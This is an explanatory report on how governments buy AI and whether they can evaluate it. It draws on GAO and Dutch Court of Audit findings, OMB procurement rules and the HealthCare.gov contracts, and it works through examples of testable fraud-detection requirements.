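# Can governments evaluate the AI systems they buy?

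## How governments buy AI and what evaluating it requires

Public procurement is the process by which government bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Governments have long used it to buy roads, uniforms and software, and they now use it to buy much of the AI that reads benefit claims, compares faces at airports or monitors computer networks for intruders. A private company, the vendor, builds the system and often keeps running it, but the public body remains answerable for what the system does to people. The buyer is the whole public body, including its contracting officers, programme managers and technical staff, because any of them may notice or miss a problem.

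Nobody knows exactly how much of this AI vendors supply. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that contractors were involved in 72% of the AI uses that US agencies had fully deployed and roughly half of those still on the way to full deployment. Only about 1,600 of some 3,600 entries included any detail on who built the system, so the true share could differ substantially. The reasons for buying are easier to establish. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, quoted one official who expects any tool built in-house to be almost obsolete by the time it is ready. Richard Dunwoodie of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told the site that he has people able to build some tools but needs them for other work, and that "I'm not getting any more people". Federal agencies have lost nearly 265,000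 workers since January 2025.

### The three phases of a purchase

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases for its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The report divides a purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases. Other countries use different names for these phases, but the sequence is much the same.

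Before awarding a contract, the buyer works out what it needs, does market research, and writes a solicitation, the published request for offers. The solicitation contains the requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must do, and the factors on which the buyer will judge offers. A benefits agency that wants help finding fraudulent claims, for example, should decide at this point whether the tool will rank claims for human review or stop payments by itself, what share of the fraud it must catch, and how many honest claimants it may wrongly flag. Vendors bid on what the solicitation contains, so a need left out of it will count for little later.

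In the award phase, the buyer compares offers, negotiates price and terms, picks a winner and signs the contract. The type of contract depends on how well the buyer can describe what it wants. According to GAO, a fixed price suits reasonably definite requirements, but when requirements are too vague to estimate the cost, the agency may instead reimburse the vendor's costs, which moves much of the risk to the taxpayer. Buyers often shorten this phase by ordering from a catalogue of approved vendors whose prices a central agency has already negotiated.

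After the buyer awards a contract, the system must pass an acceptance test before the buyer uses it or pays for it. The buyer then oversees the vendor's work, decides whether to renew, and eventually leaves, ideally with its data in a form that another vendor can use. This phase is mostly paperwork for office furniture, but it may be the hardest one for AI because of what agencies are buying.

Governments sometimes buy a custom AI system. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, paid a single vendor to develop AI that would look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. Sometimes they license an existing product, as when the Department of Homeland Security bought face-matching software at a fixed price. But most of the contracts GAO examined were for a service, in which the vendor hosts the model and the agency sends it questions or cases to answer. The vendor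 can replace the model without any change to the contract, so the system in use may no longer be the one that passed the acceptance test. GAO's auditors still think a service is often the better choice, since AI needs continuing assessment and a service contract can provide for it. That seems right if the buyer does the assessing, because otherwise the vendor can change the system and only the vendor can see how it performs afterward.

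Governments also acquire AI without setting out to buy it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, who found more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone, describe states acquiring AI when they renew broader technology contracts to which the vendor has added AI features. In these purchases, the government may not have written any requirements for the AI.

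### How much governments buy

The volume of government AI is rising steeply by every measure, though the figures differ. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to the Federal Chief Information Officer, cited by GAO. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers 11 agencies, where listed uses of AI rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period, and uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government.

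The US federal government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives this as a 105% rise on the previous year, while Brookings gives a 69% rise. They differ because the first uses a 2024 figure of 1,757 and the second must use one a little over 2,100. Both percentages are rough, because agencies fill in the inventory themselves, some offices have listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, and the Department of Defense does not have to report.

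Contract data do include Defense, and they show far larger growth. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) puts obligations, the money agencies have committed, at $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which is what agencies would spend if they used them in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 472 AI contracts in 2022, 961 in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. Defense holds 98.9% of the potential value, so statements about "federal AI spending" are nearly always about the military. Most of the systems that make decisions about ordinary citizens are in the remaining 1.1%.

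In these data, fixed-price contracts are becoming more common, which Dawson and colleagues take as a sign that agencies better understand what they are ordering. But contracts that reimburse costs or depend on later orders still make up most of the potential value, so agencies probably don't yet know exactly what they want for most of the money.

Britain shows the same trend on a smaller scale. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 554 AI contracts awarded by UK public bodies in 2026 up to October, worth between £1.54 billion and £1.59 billion (the page gives both figures), against £1.18 billion in the whole of 2025. Piggott writes for Tussell, which sells procurement data to government suppliers. The count relies on keywords in contract titles and descriptions, so it will miss AI that isn't mentioned there. There does not seem to be an official total. Asked in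 a parliamentary question in March 2026 for the value of all departments' AI contracts since July 2024, the minister Ian Murray gave no figure and pointed to the websites that carry notices of contracts above £12,000 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

### Testing a system that is sometimes wrong

Ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote. If the law grants a payment to households below a certain income, a tester can enter incomes on either side of the line and check whether the program decides each case correctly. A wrong answer is a defect, and a programmer can find its cause. US approval procedures are still largely designed for this kind of product. An agency grants an "authorization to operate" after a security assessment at one point in time.

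A fraud detector that has learned from past claims has no such rule to follow. It makes estimates, and some will be wrong however well the vendor has built it. Brookings adds that an administrator can trace a surprising database result step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI recommendation to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. So the buyer has to ask how often the system is wrong, on which cases, and how much harm each kind of error does. Missing a fraudulent claim wastes money, while accusing an honest claimant may leave that person unable to pay the rent. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

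Four quantities do most of the work. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches, here the share of fraudulent claims that it flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the thing looked for that it correctly clears, here the share of honest claims that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing is really present. Precision is the share of the system's alerts that turn out to be right, and it depends on the other three:

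$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

A fraud-detection tool's precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually fraudulent, depends on how common fraud is in the claims it is tested on. Applied to 100,000 claims of which 1% are fraudulent, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims but also flag 4,950 honest ones, so its precision would be about 15%. If the vendor tested the same tool on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, precision would be about 95%, and the vendor could truthfully report that figure. Accuracy alone is even more misleading, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the original 100,000 claims.

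Held-out test data are cases with known answers that the vendor has never seen. Buyers need them because a model can do very well on the examples that shaped it and much less well on new ones. Model drift is a decline in a system's reliability over time, usually because the cases it handles have changed, for example when fraudsters switch methods or a new benefit brings in a different kind of claimant. Rerunning last year's test will show whether a vendor's update has made the model worse, but it will not reveal drift because the test doesn't include the new kinds of cases. To detect drift, the buyer has to collect recent cases.

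### What a competent buyer can do

A buyer needs four abilities to do all of this, but does not need to build models or understand their inner workings. These abilities are a reasonable standard for judging any agency.

1. It can write a testable requirement. No vendor can fail "the tool shall use advanced AI to reduce fraud". A vendor can fail a requirement to catch at least 80% of confirmed fraud among last year's claims while flagging no more than 2% of the honest ones.
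2. It can tell a supported claim from an unsupported one. Faced with "95% precision", it asks who measured that, on which cases and at what base rate.
3. It can test on its own cases, with its own staff or with outside help whose results it is able to interpret.
4. It can notice failure in use and act on it, which means checking outcomes after launch and being able to demand a repair, switch the system off or leave the contract.

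The abilities depend on one another. An acceptance test needs a requirement to test against, and monitoring needs the acceptance result as its baseline. A buyer that is good at the first three but weak at monitoring will know how the system used to perform but may not know how it performs now. A policy that tells staff to test, or a contract that permits them to, doesn't show that anyone has the ability to do it.

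### What US rules ask of buyers

The closest official counterpart to this yardstick is memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued it on April 3, 2025 to replace a Biden administration memo. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after that date, and to renewals from then on. OMB exempted the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is a minor feature. Because so much federal AI spending is at the Defense Department, the exemption for national security systems may put a large part of that spending outside the memo, although not every military purchase is such a system.

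OMB tells agencies to assemble a team before awarding a contract, with expertise ranging from contracting and cybersecurity to civil rights. The agency must also determine early on, as far as practicable, whether the AI is high-impact, the government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Where practicable, the agency should see demonstrations in conditions close to real use. OMB strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they want and let the vendor choose the method.

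OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, sets its strictest requirements for the award phase. When agencies evaluate offers, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions." GAO's summary of the memo understates this requirement by listing it among the things agencies "are encouraged" to do. The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will encounter in use. The vendor must allow the access and time needed for these evaluations. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then oversee them closely and, if practicable, obtain results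 detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

OMB's guidance is weaker on changes that vendors make to their products. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor roll back to the old one if it falls short. It also says agencies "should consider" requiring advance notice of new AI features. These are arguably the terms a buyer needs most for a service whose model may change every few months.

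After awarding a contract, the agency must have an official authorize the system before deployment, and it must monitor the system's performance and any emerging risks to privacy and civil rights. Where practicable, it should also periodically evaluate whether the system is worth its cost, and set criteria for retiring it. If the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should work with the vendor to recover its data.

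Together these instructions cover all four abilities, but they make many allowances for what is practicable. OMB's later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), added a different kind of requirement. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to change their policies so that contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, address compliance with those principles. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has also drafted an AI contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected to the clause in August 2026.

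The UK's Procurement Act 2023 and the EU's 2014 procurement directive are general purchasing laws. They regulate competition, publicity and the choice of a winner, but do not prescribe how a buyer should test AI. The EU's AI-specific rules come from the AI Act, which places duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems whether or not the customer is a government. The UK relies mostly on guidance.

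## What audits of government IT projects can show about AI buyers

OMB's memo describes what a buyer should do, but the best evidence of what buyers do comes from public auditors, who can demand contracts and internal files that outsiders rarely see. Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an audit office independent of the ministers whose spending it checks. In the US this is GAO, and in the Netherlands it is the Netherlands Court of Audit. *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), a set of conference slides from the Dutch court, describes the court's two kinds of work. Regularity audits deal with the government's annual reports. Performance audits examine whether policies have their intended effects and whether central government works efficiently.

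GAO's study of AI purchases was a performance audit, and none of its steps required running the software. The auditors chose cases, read the contracts, interviewed the responsible officials, compared what they heard with OMB's guidance and sent the agencies a draft for comment. They then published recommendations, which GAO lists as open until it confirms that the agency has acted.

### Thirteen AI purchases at four US agencies

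GAO examined four purchases by the Department of Homeland Security, four by Defense, three by Veterans Affairs (VA) and two by the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that these agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose a varied sample, which includes face matching at airports, seizure-detection software, targeting for a combat vehicle and a chatbot inside a maintenance-tracking program. GAO warns that findings from this sample can't be generalized.

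GAO found its civilian cases mostly through agencies' public inventories of AI uses and news reports, and its military ones through a classified list of more than 200 activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of the 20 agency inventories it checked had complete information on every use. Systems missing from the inventories were unlikely to enter the sample, and they are probably the ones that get the least evaluation. All 44 contracts also predate OMB's April 2025 memo, so they cannot show whether agencies follow the current rules.

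Officials described six problem areas:

- getting access to technical experts
- protecting government data and intellectual property rights
- purchasing procedures too slow for the technology
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before the award and evaluating afterward
- understanding prices and total cost

GAO reports that all five agencies it interviewed (the four above and the Department of Commerce) faced all six problems. This is a little less striking than it sounds because the auditors kept only the problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them, and then checked that each group was an issue at all five. Most officials would also say yes if asked whether testing AI is difficult.

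VA staff who were buying software to help assess benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to set good factors for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. The Army did better, but on price, which is the easiest part of an AI offer to judge. It turned down targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle when the proposed licence cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

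GAO's firmest finding is that none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, although OMB wants agencies to share what they learn through an online repository. The auditors read the departments' AI policies and found no formal requirement to record lessons, so they did not have to rely on interviews. Officials at every agency said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that each agency start collecting lessons, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open that month, which means only that it had not yet confirmed any action.

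### SoKAT, a tool that VA stopped and did not write about

VA commissioned a custom tool, SoKAT, to search survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, and meant to use its findings to alert crisis responders. Before ordering it, VA had looked at products in the government catalogue and elsewhere. VA retired the tool in January 2023, before it had gone into production. Officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing solutions enough to justify the extra cost.

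This is a success in one respect. Unlike many buyers, VA compared a new system with what it already had and stopped paying before the system reached veterans.

But the officials documented no lessons, and VA has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. The people running those would want to know how many at-risk veterans SoKAT identified that existing methods missed, how many false alerts it raised, and how VA made the comparison. Without a record, outsiders cannot tell whether VA tested SoKAT well enough to justify dropping it.

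Something similar happened at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which bought a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. FEMA staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions that differed from those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record. FEMA then chose to continue with the vendor for another 12 months, and by February 2026 it had retired the system.

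In both cases the staff seem to have been able to notice a problem, but the agencies had no way to keep that knowledge once those people moved on. Federal agencies have lost many employees since January 2025.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

A different kind of audit sets a standard first and then checks systems against it, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in consultation with government organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, with ethical questions included in all four. The court then applied it to nine algorithms in *Algoritmes getoetst* ("algorithms tested", 2022).

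The auditors looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses, in areas where they thought improper use was most likely. They therefore draw no general conclusions about the Dutch government, and the failure rate is probably higher than a random sample would give. But they considered only algorithms still in use, which tends to lower the failure rate. This excluded a risk model for benefit claims that the Dutch data protection authority had found discriminatory because of how it used nationality.

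An algorithm met the framework if the organisation had taken measures against every important risk. It failed if a high risk remained on even one important point, so an algorithm could fail even if its answers were correct.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technical complexity | Outsourced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps judge medical fitness to drive | Simple | No | Met |
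| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Simple | No | Met |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Simple | No | Met |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Simple | No | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits office | Helps assess housing benefit claims | Simple | No | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
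| Social insurance bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Simple | No | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Complex | No | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Simple | Yes | Failed on several counts |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Complex | Yes | Failed on several counts |

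Three of the nine algorithms passed. Both technically complex algorithms failed, as did both outsourced ones. The sample is far too small to show that buyers lose control when they outsource. If chance alone had decided which six failed, both outsourced algorithms would have been among them about 42% of the time.

The explanation of how control was lost is better evidence than the count. An outside vendor developed and ran the identity data office's software for checking passport photos, under an agreement with no clear terms about the algorithm. As a result, the office could not check whether the software still did what it was for, did not know which features of a photo it used, and could not find out whether it rejected the photos of some nationalities more often. The auditors call the algorithm a black box for its own buyer, but they report that algorithms are often not black boxes to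 auditors, who saw the models in use and could follow in outline how they worked. So the office's trouble came from its contract at least as much as from the technology.

The office accepted the findings on its controls but said it had already solved the problem of checking on the supplier. In its reply, which the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) published, the office wrote that the vendor may no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge, and that neither citizens nor the authorities that issue documents had complained. Notice of a change is useful, but the office would still need a test to know whether the change made the software worse. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people whose photos the software rejects will probably blame the photo.

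The other failures had less to do with purchasing. The enterprise agency, the benefits office and the social insurance bank could not show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias, although it learned from past records that may reflect where officers had patrolled most. More generally, the auditors found that organisations did not routinely have the expertise to look for bias, and that some skipped evaluations they could have done. In large processing systems, staff often took the absence of error messages as proof that the algorithm worked. This is reasonable for software that follows written rules, but a model produces no error message when it misjudges a photo.

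### A survey of 433 Dutch AI systems

Most of the nine algorithms were simple programs, and several just applied rules written into law, so the audit is better evidence about software in general than about AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) ("focus on AI in central government") covered only systems that learn from data. Seventy government organisations listed 433 of them, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

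The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024, English summary) found that organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) were living up to expectations. One possible reason it gives is that nobody had set goals in advance. Those buyers failed to write a testable requirement, which is the first ability a buyer needs. Oddly, organisations knew more about the systems they had abandoned. Performance was unknown for only 17% of these, and organisations judged that 58% had performed as expected or better.

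The auditors did not verify the organisations' answers. An official who likes a system may well report that it meets expectations without having measured anything, so the true share of unevaluated systems could easily be higher than 35%.

Organisations in the survey had bought only 83 (29%) of the 287 systems they were using or trialling, and had built 115 entirely themselves. The 35% covers bought and home-built systems together, so it cannot show that buying AI makes evaluation harder. If anything, it suggests that a government can also fail to measure AI it builds itself. One organisation worried that AI could arrive unnoticed inside ordinary IT products, as it can when US states renew technology contracts.

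### How often IT projects go wrong

Governments have bought conventional IT for far longer than AI, so its record gives a rough idea of what to expect from AI purchases. The largest study of costs, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, worth $56.5 billion in 2015 dollars. It examined the distribution of overruns because managers commonly assume a bell curve, in which extreme cases almost never happen.

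The overruns followed a power law. Most projects had fairly small overruns and a few had enormous ones. In a power law, the share of projects whose overrun exceeds some large value $x$ shrinks only slowly as $x$ grows:

$$P(\text{overrun} > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how fast the tail thins. Suppose that 2.3% of projects cost more than double their budget. On a bell curve centred on zero overrun, about 3 projects in 100,000 would cost more than triple their budget. Under a power law with an $\alpha$ of 2, chosen only for illustration, about 570 in 100,000 would. If the power law held, a department that planned with the bell curve would underestimate the number of these disasters by a factor of nearly 200, while being right about ordinary projects.

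The proposed cause is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so one faulty component can set off a chain of problems in others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues showed in a computer simulation that this mechanism can produce such a distribution of cost overruns, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it caused the real ones. They also cite an earlier estimate that large IT projects run 45% over budget on average. With a distribution like this, the average is a poor guide to any particular project's overrun.

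US agencies are usually judged by how many audit recommendations they have not carried out. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) reports that 463 of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made since 2010, about a quarter, were still open as of January 2025, including 32 of the 69 it marked as priorities. GAO has listed federal IT buying and management as a high-risk area since 2015, and it names weak planning, poorly defined requirements and poor oversight as recurring causes of problems. The count of open recommendations is not a failure rate, because it depends on how many audits GAO chose to do and includes some recommendations that are recent or slow to carry out.

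### Whether IT failures predict AI failures

The main reason to expect the same trouble with AI is that the departments that struggled to define requirements and oversee vendors for ordinary software are now buying AI, often with the same staff. VA, the department behind SoKAT, had 38 open recommendations under its chief information officer in January 2026, all about cybersecurity or IT buying and management, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026). The Dutch auditors say they had seen weak IT controls like those around the algorithms across central government for years.

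The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) reports that ministries had made no risk assessment for 84 of their 126 most important public cloud services, or 67%. In the AI survey, organisations could not confirm a risk assessment for 155 of 287 systems, or 54%. The figures are not fully comparable, because the AI figure includes early experiments and cases where the organisation did not know whether an assessment existed. Still, the share is no higher for AI than for cloud services, most likely because government organisations tend to adopt technology first and assess it later.

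There is good reason to discount the IT record, though, because much of it consists of post-mortems. An auditor who knows that a project collapsed will find vague requirements and ignored warnings in the files, and they will look like the cause. Successful projects may have had the same faults, but nobody looks for them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 projects fail, and that 180 of the failures and 480 of the successes had vague requirements. An auditor who read only the failures would find vague requirements in 90% of them and might think them fatal, yet 73% of the projects with vague requirements succeeded. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms is less open to this objection because the auditors fixed their criteria beforehand and did not select for known failures, so it deserves more weight than its small sample suggests.

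An existing AI product should be easier to evaluate than a custom IT system. A department has to build most of a custom payroll system before it can see whether the system works, but it can try out an existing chatbot or document reader on a few hundred real cases before committing much money. Buying AI as a service should also avoid some of the overruns in Flyvbjerg's data, at least until the buyer has to connect it to older systems.

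However, AI errors are harder to see. When Canada's Phoenix payroll system went wrong, many civil servants could tell from their pay. A mistaken fraud alert looks just like a correct one, and the person who could correct it is the one under suspicion. This problem is older than AI. Officials trusted Michigan's MiDAS system when it accused innocent benefit claimants of fraud, and the British Post Office's Horizon system when it showed shortfalls that did not exist, though neither used machine learning.

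The IT statistics barely measure errors of this kind. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose to measure cost against budget rather than whether the finished system met its users' needs. An AI service could arrive on time and within budget and still be wrong about one claimant in ten. The IT record can help predict where AI purchases will go wrong, above all in requirements and oversight, but it is a poor guide to how often they will. It probably also makes testing look easier than it will be.

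### Telling "did not" from "could not"

Auditors are good at establishing that something is missing. For example, they can read a contract and see whether it gives the buyer a right to inspect the algorithm. They can also show that good practice is possible. The Dutch fines agency has a written agreement on service quality with the vehicle authority that supplies its data, and it regularly monitors performance and disruptions. However, matching number plates to addresses is much easier to monitor than a model that makes predictions.

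It is much harder for an auditor to show that a buyer lacked the ability to do better. HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website that broke down at its launch in 2013, had to open on a fixed date, and a deadline like that can make a project fail even when its staff know what is wrong. Interviews do not settle the matter either, because officials have a reason to blame a shortage of experts, which is a complaint about budgets, before their own decisions. They may still be right. The Dutch organisations also named insufficient expertise as an obstacle, in a survey where they had no failed project to explain.

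Evidence on the same buyer at two different times is more useful. The Department of Defense's Maven programme picks out potential targets in images for people to assess. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and that they have written increasingly specific requirements into later contracts. An audit of the first contracts alone would have made the programme look incapable. By the officials' account, it had chosen speed and learned to write requirements from the problems that followed.

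## Writing requirements that can be tested

Maven's managers learned to write requirements after their first contracts went badly. Officials start with a need, such as losing less money to benefit fraud, and turn it into requirements. They then choose evaluation factors and write contract terms that bind the winner. If nobody has settled what the agency wants, the requirement will be too vague to test. A precise requirement does little good if the agency scores offers on something else, such as the quality of the project plan. A vendor can also win with a promise that the agency never writes into the contract.

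### What went wrong with HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 if their state does not run its own marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, opened it on October 1, 2013, and many people could not use it. Few government purchases have left such a detailed record, though it was not an AI project. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) examined the main contracts, and HHS OIG (2017), a case study by the department's inspector general, drew on interviews with 86 officials, staff and contractors.

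In September 2011 CMS hired CGI Federal to build the marketplace system, which handles applications and enrolment, and QSSI to build a data hub that checks applicants' details against other agencies' records. CMS did not yet know how many states or people the marketplace would serve, and it had not finished writing the regulations. Its work statements therefore asked for both systems to be "flexible, adaptable, and modular" so that they could take on further functions later. A vendor could hardly fail that requirement. After the launch, CMS had to raise the site's capacity from 50 terabytes to 400.

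Many of the gaps were undecided policy questions, which no technical writer could have filled. For example, the decision on whether every member of a family had to prove their identity, or only one, came late. CMS kept changing the requirements through 2012 and into 2013, and a member of its technical staff told HHS OIG that this "allowed the developers to hide". When requirements keep changing, a developer can blame the latest change for late or faulty software.

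The evaluation factors did not help much either. CMS gave cost and technical quality equal weight, and the technical factors included the proposed design, the project plan and the staffing plan. A vendor can write all three well without being able to build the system. HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement* found that CMS did not thoroughly review vendors' past performance for two key contracts. Only 16 pre-approved companies could bid to build the marketplace system. Four did, and CMS found only CGI's offer technically acceptable, so the cost half of the score probably made no difference.

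By February 2014 the money committed to the marketplace system had risen from $55.7 million to more than $209 million, and the money for the data hub from $29.9 million to $84.5 million. GAO attributes the increases mainly to new and changing requirements, which poor oversight made worse. CGI told the auditors that about $60 million went on hardware and software that CMS had expected another contractor to supply. If so, the government would probably have had to spend nearly 40% of the increase for the marketplace system anyway.

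CMS also failed to control who gave the vendors instructions. Under US purchasing rules, only the contracting officer may change a contract, but several other officials dealt with the vendors day to day, and contractors complained of getting different answers to the same question. GAO found that CMS staff had approved extra work on the marketplace system about 40 times without the authority to do so and without the contracting officer's knowledge, at a total cost of over $30 million. CMS later decided that the work had been necessary, which suggests that the original requirements had left out a good deal that the system needed.

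The vague requirements left CMS with little leverage over the vendor. Both orders reimbursed the vendor's costs and added a fixed fee, so CMS could withhold only the part of the fee that related to fixing defects. Officials found it hard to separate that work from CGI's other work, and they refused to pay only about $267,000 of $12.5 million in fees. The fee CGI could earn had grown from $3.4 million to more than $13.2 million because CMS negotiated a higher fee as it added work. CMS opened the site without verifying that the marketplace system met its performance requirements.

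CMS had built a prototype and a clear technical framework before it ordered the data hub. The hub's requirements changed less, and it generally worked at launch. The work statements for both systems contained the same "flexible" phrase, so the difference lay in how much CMS knew about what it wanted. However, the hub was also technically easier, and its cost still nearly tripled. There is stronger evidence from January 2014, when Accenture took over the marketplace system from CGI on a contract worth an estimated $91 million. By June the cost had passed $175 million, partly because of new requirements. CGI was partly at fault, and the inspector general describes its developers working from outdated versions of the code. But costs kept climbing under a new vendor, so CMS was probably a large part of the problem.

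### Why "95% accurate" is not a requirement

Even after settling every policy question, a buyer of AI can write a requirement that doesn't test whether the system works. Suppose a benefits agency asks for a fraud detector that is "95% accurate" and then receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 (1%) are fraudulent. The tool described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would classify 94.95% of the claims correctly and fail the requirement. A program that never flags anything would classify 99% correctly and pass, even though it would catch no fraud.

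| Tool | Frauds caught (of 100) | Honest claims flagged (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | Undefined |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 90 | 495 | 94.95% | 15% |
| 80% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 80 | 198 | 97.8% | 29% |

The useless program scores highest on accuracy because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally and there are far more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Accuracy doesn't help the agency choose between the other two tools either. The more sensitive one catches 10 more frauds and flags 297 more honest people, so it is the better choice only if catching one more fraud is worth about 30 wrongful flags. If the average fraud costs $3,000, each wrongful flag would have to cost less than about $100, counting both staff time and harm to the claimant. The harm alone could easily exceed that for someone whose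 rent money arrives late. The vendor shouldn't make this judgment, but an agency that asks only for accuracy leaves it to the vendor without noticing.

### What a testable AI requirement contains

Even a requirement that a vendor can clearly fail, such as catching at least 80% of confirmed fraud while flagging no more than 2% of honest claims, leaves the parties several things to argue about later.

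The first is the population, meaning the cases on which the percentages must hold. A vendor will prefer to test on clean, typical claims, but the agency also receives badly scanned forms and claims from people with unusual work histories. "Confirmed fraud" is a problem too, because it includes only the fraud that the agency's existing methods found. A tool could score well by copying those methods and missing the same fraud. Ideally investigators would check a random sample of claims, including ones nobody suspected, though at a 1% fraud rate they would have to check about 100 claims for each fraud they found.

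An error rate depends on whether it is counted per document or per claimant. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of honest documents, a claimant who submits three honest documents has about a 14% chance of at least one wrongful flag, assuming the errors are independent. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a 5% error rate even though the agency finds that about 14% of such claimants are wrongly flagged.

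The staff who work through the alerts will care about precision, but it is a poor requirement to set for a vendor because it falls when fraud becomes rarer, even if the tool hasn't changed. Sensitivity and the share of honest claims flagged are fairer to both sides, although they can also shift if the kinds of fraud change. The agency can use them to work out the expected precision when it plans staffing. It should also require the tool to meet both thresholds at the same setting. Most such tools produce a score, and the user decides how high a score triggers an alert, so a vendor could otherwise show 80% sensitivity at one setting and flag only 2% of honest claims at another.

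Any test result has a margin of error. A tool that caught 90 of the 100 frauds in a test might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The requirement should therefore specify whether the measured rate or the low end of that range must meet the threshold, which affects how many cases the test needs.

A tool can also meet an overall limit while wrongly flagging one group much more often than others. If 1.5% of honest claimants in a group making up 90% of the total are wrongly flagged, and 6.5% of the remaining claimants are, the overall rate is 2% and the tool passes. The requirement needs a limit for each group the agency has reason to worry about, and the agency needs to know which group each test case belongs to.

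Put together, the requirement might read like this:

> The agency will draw a random sample of housing benefit claims from the past twelve months. Its investigators will check the claims, and the vendor will not see them. With each claim counted once, the tool must flag at least 80% of the fraudulent claims and no more than 2% of the honest ones at a single setting. Both limits must hold at the less favourable end of a 95% confidence interval. The tool must not flag more than 3% of honest claims in any listed age, nationality or disability group. The agency values catching one more fraud as highly as avoiding 20 wrongful flags.

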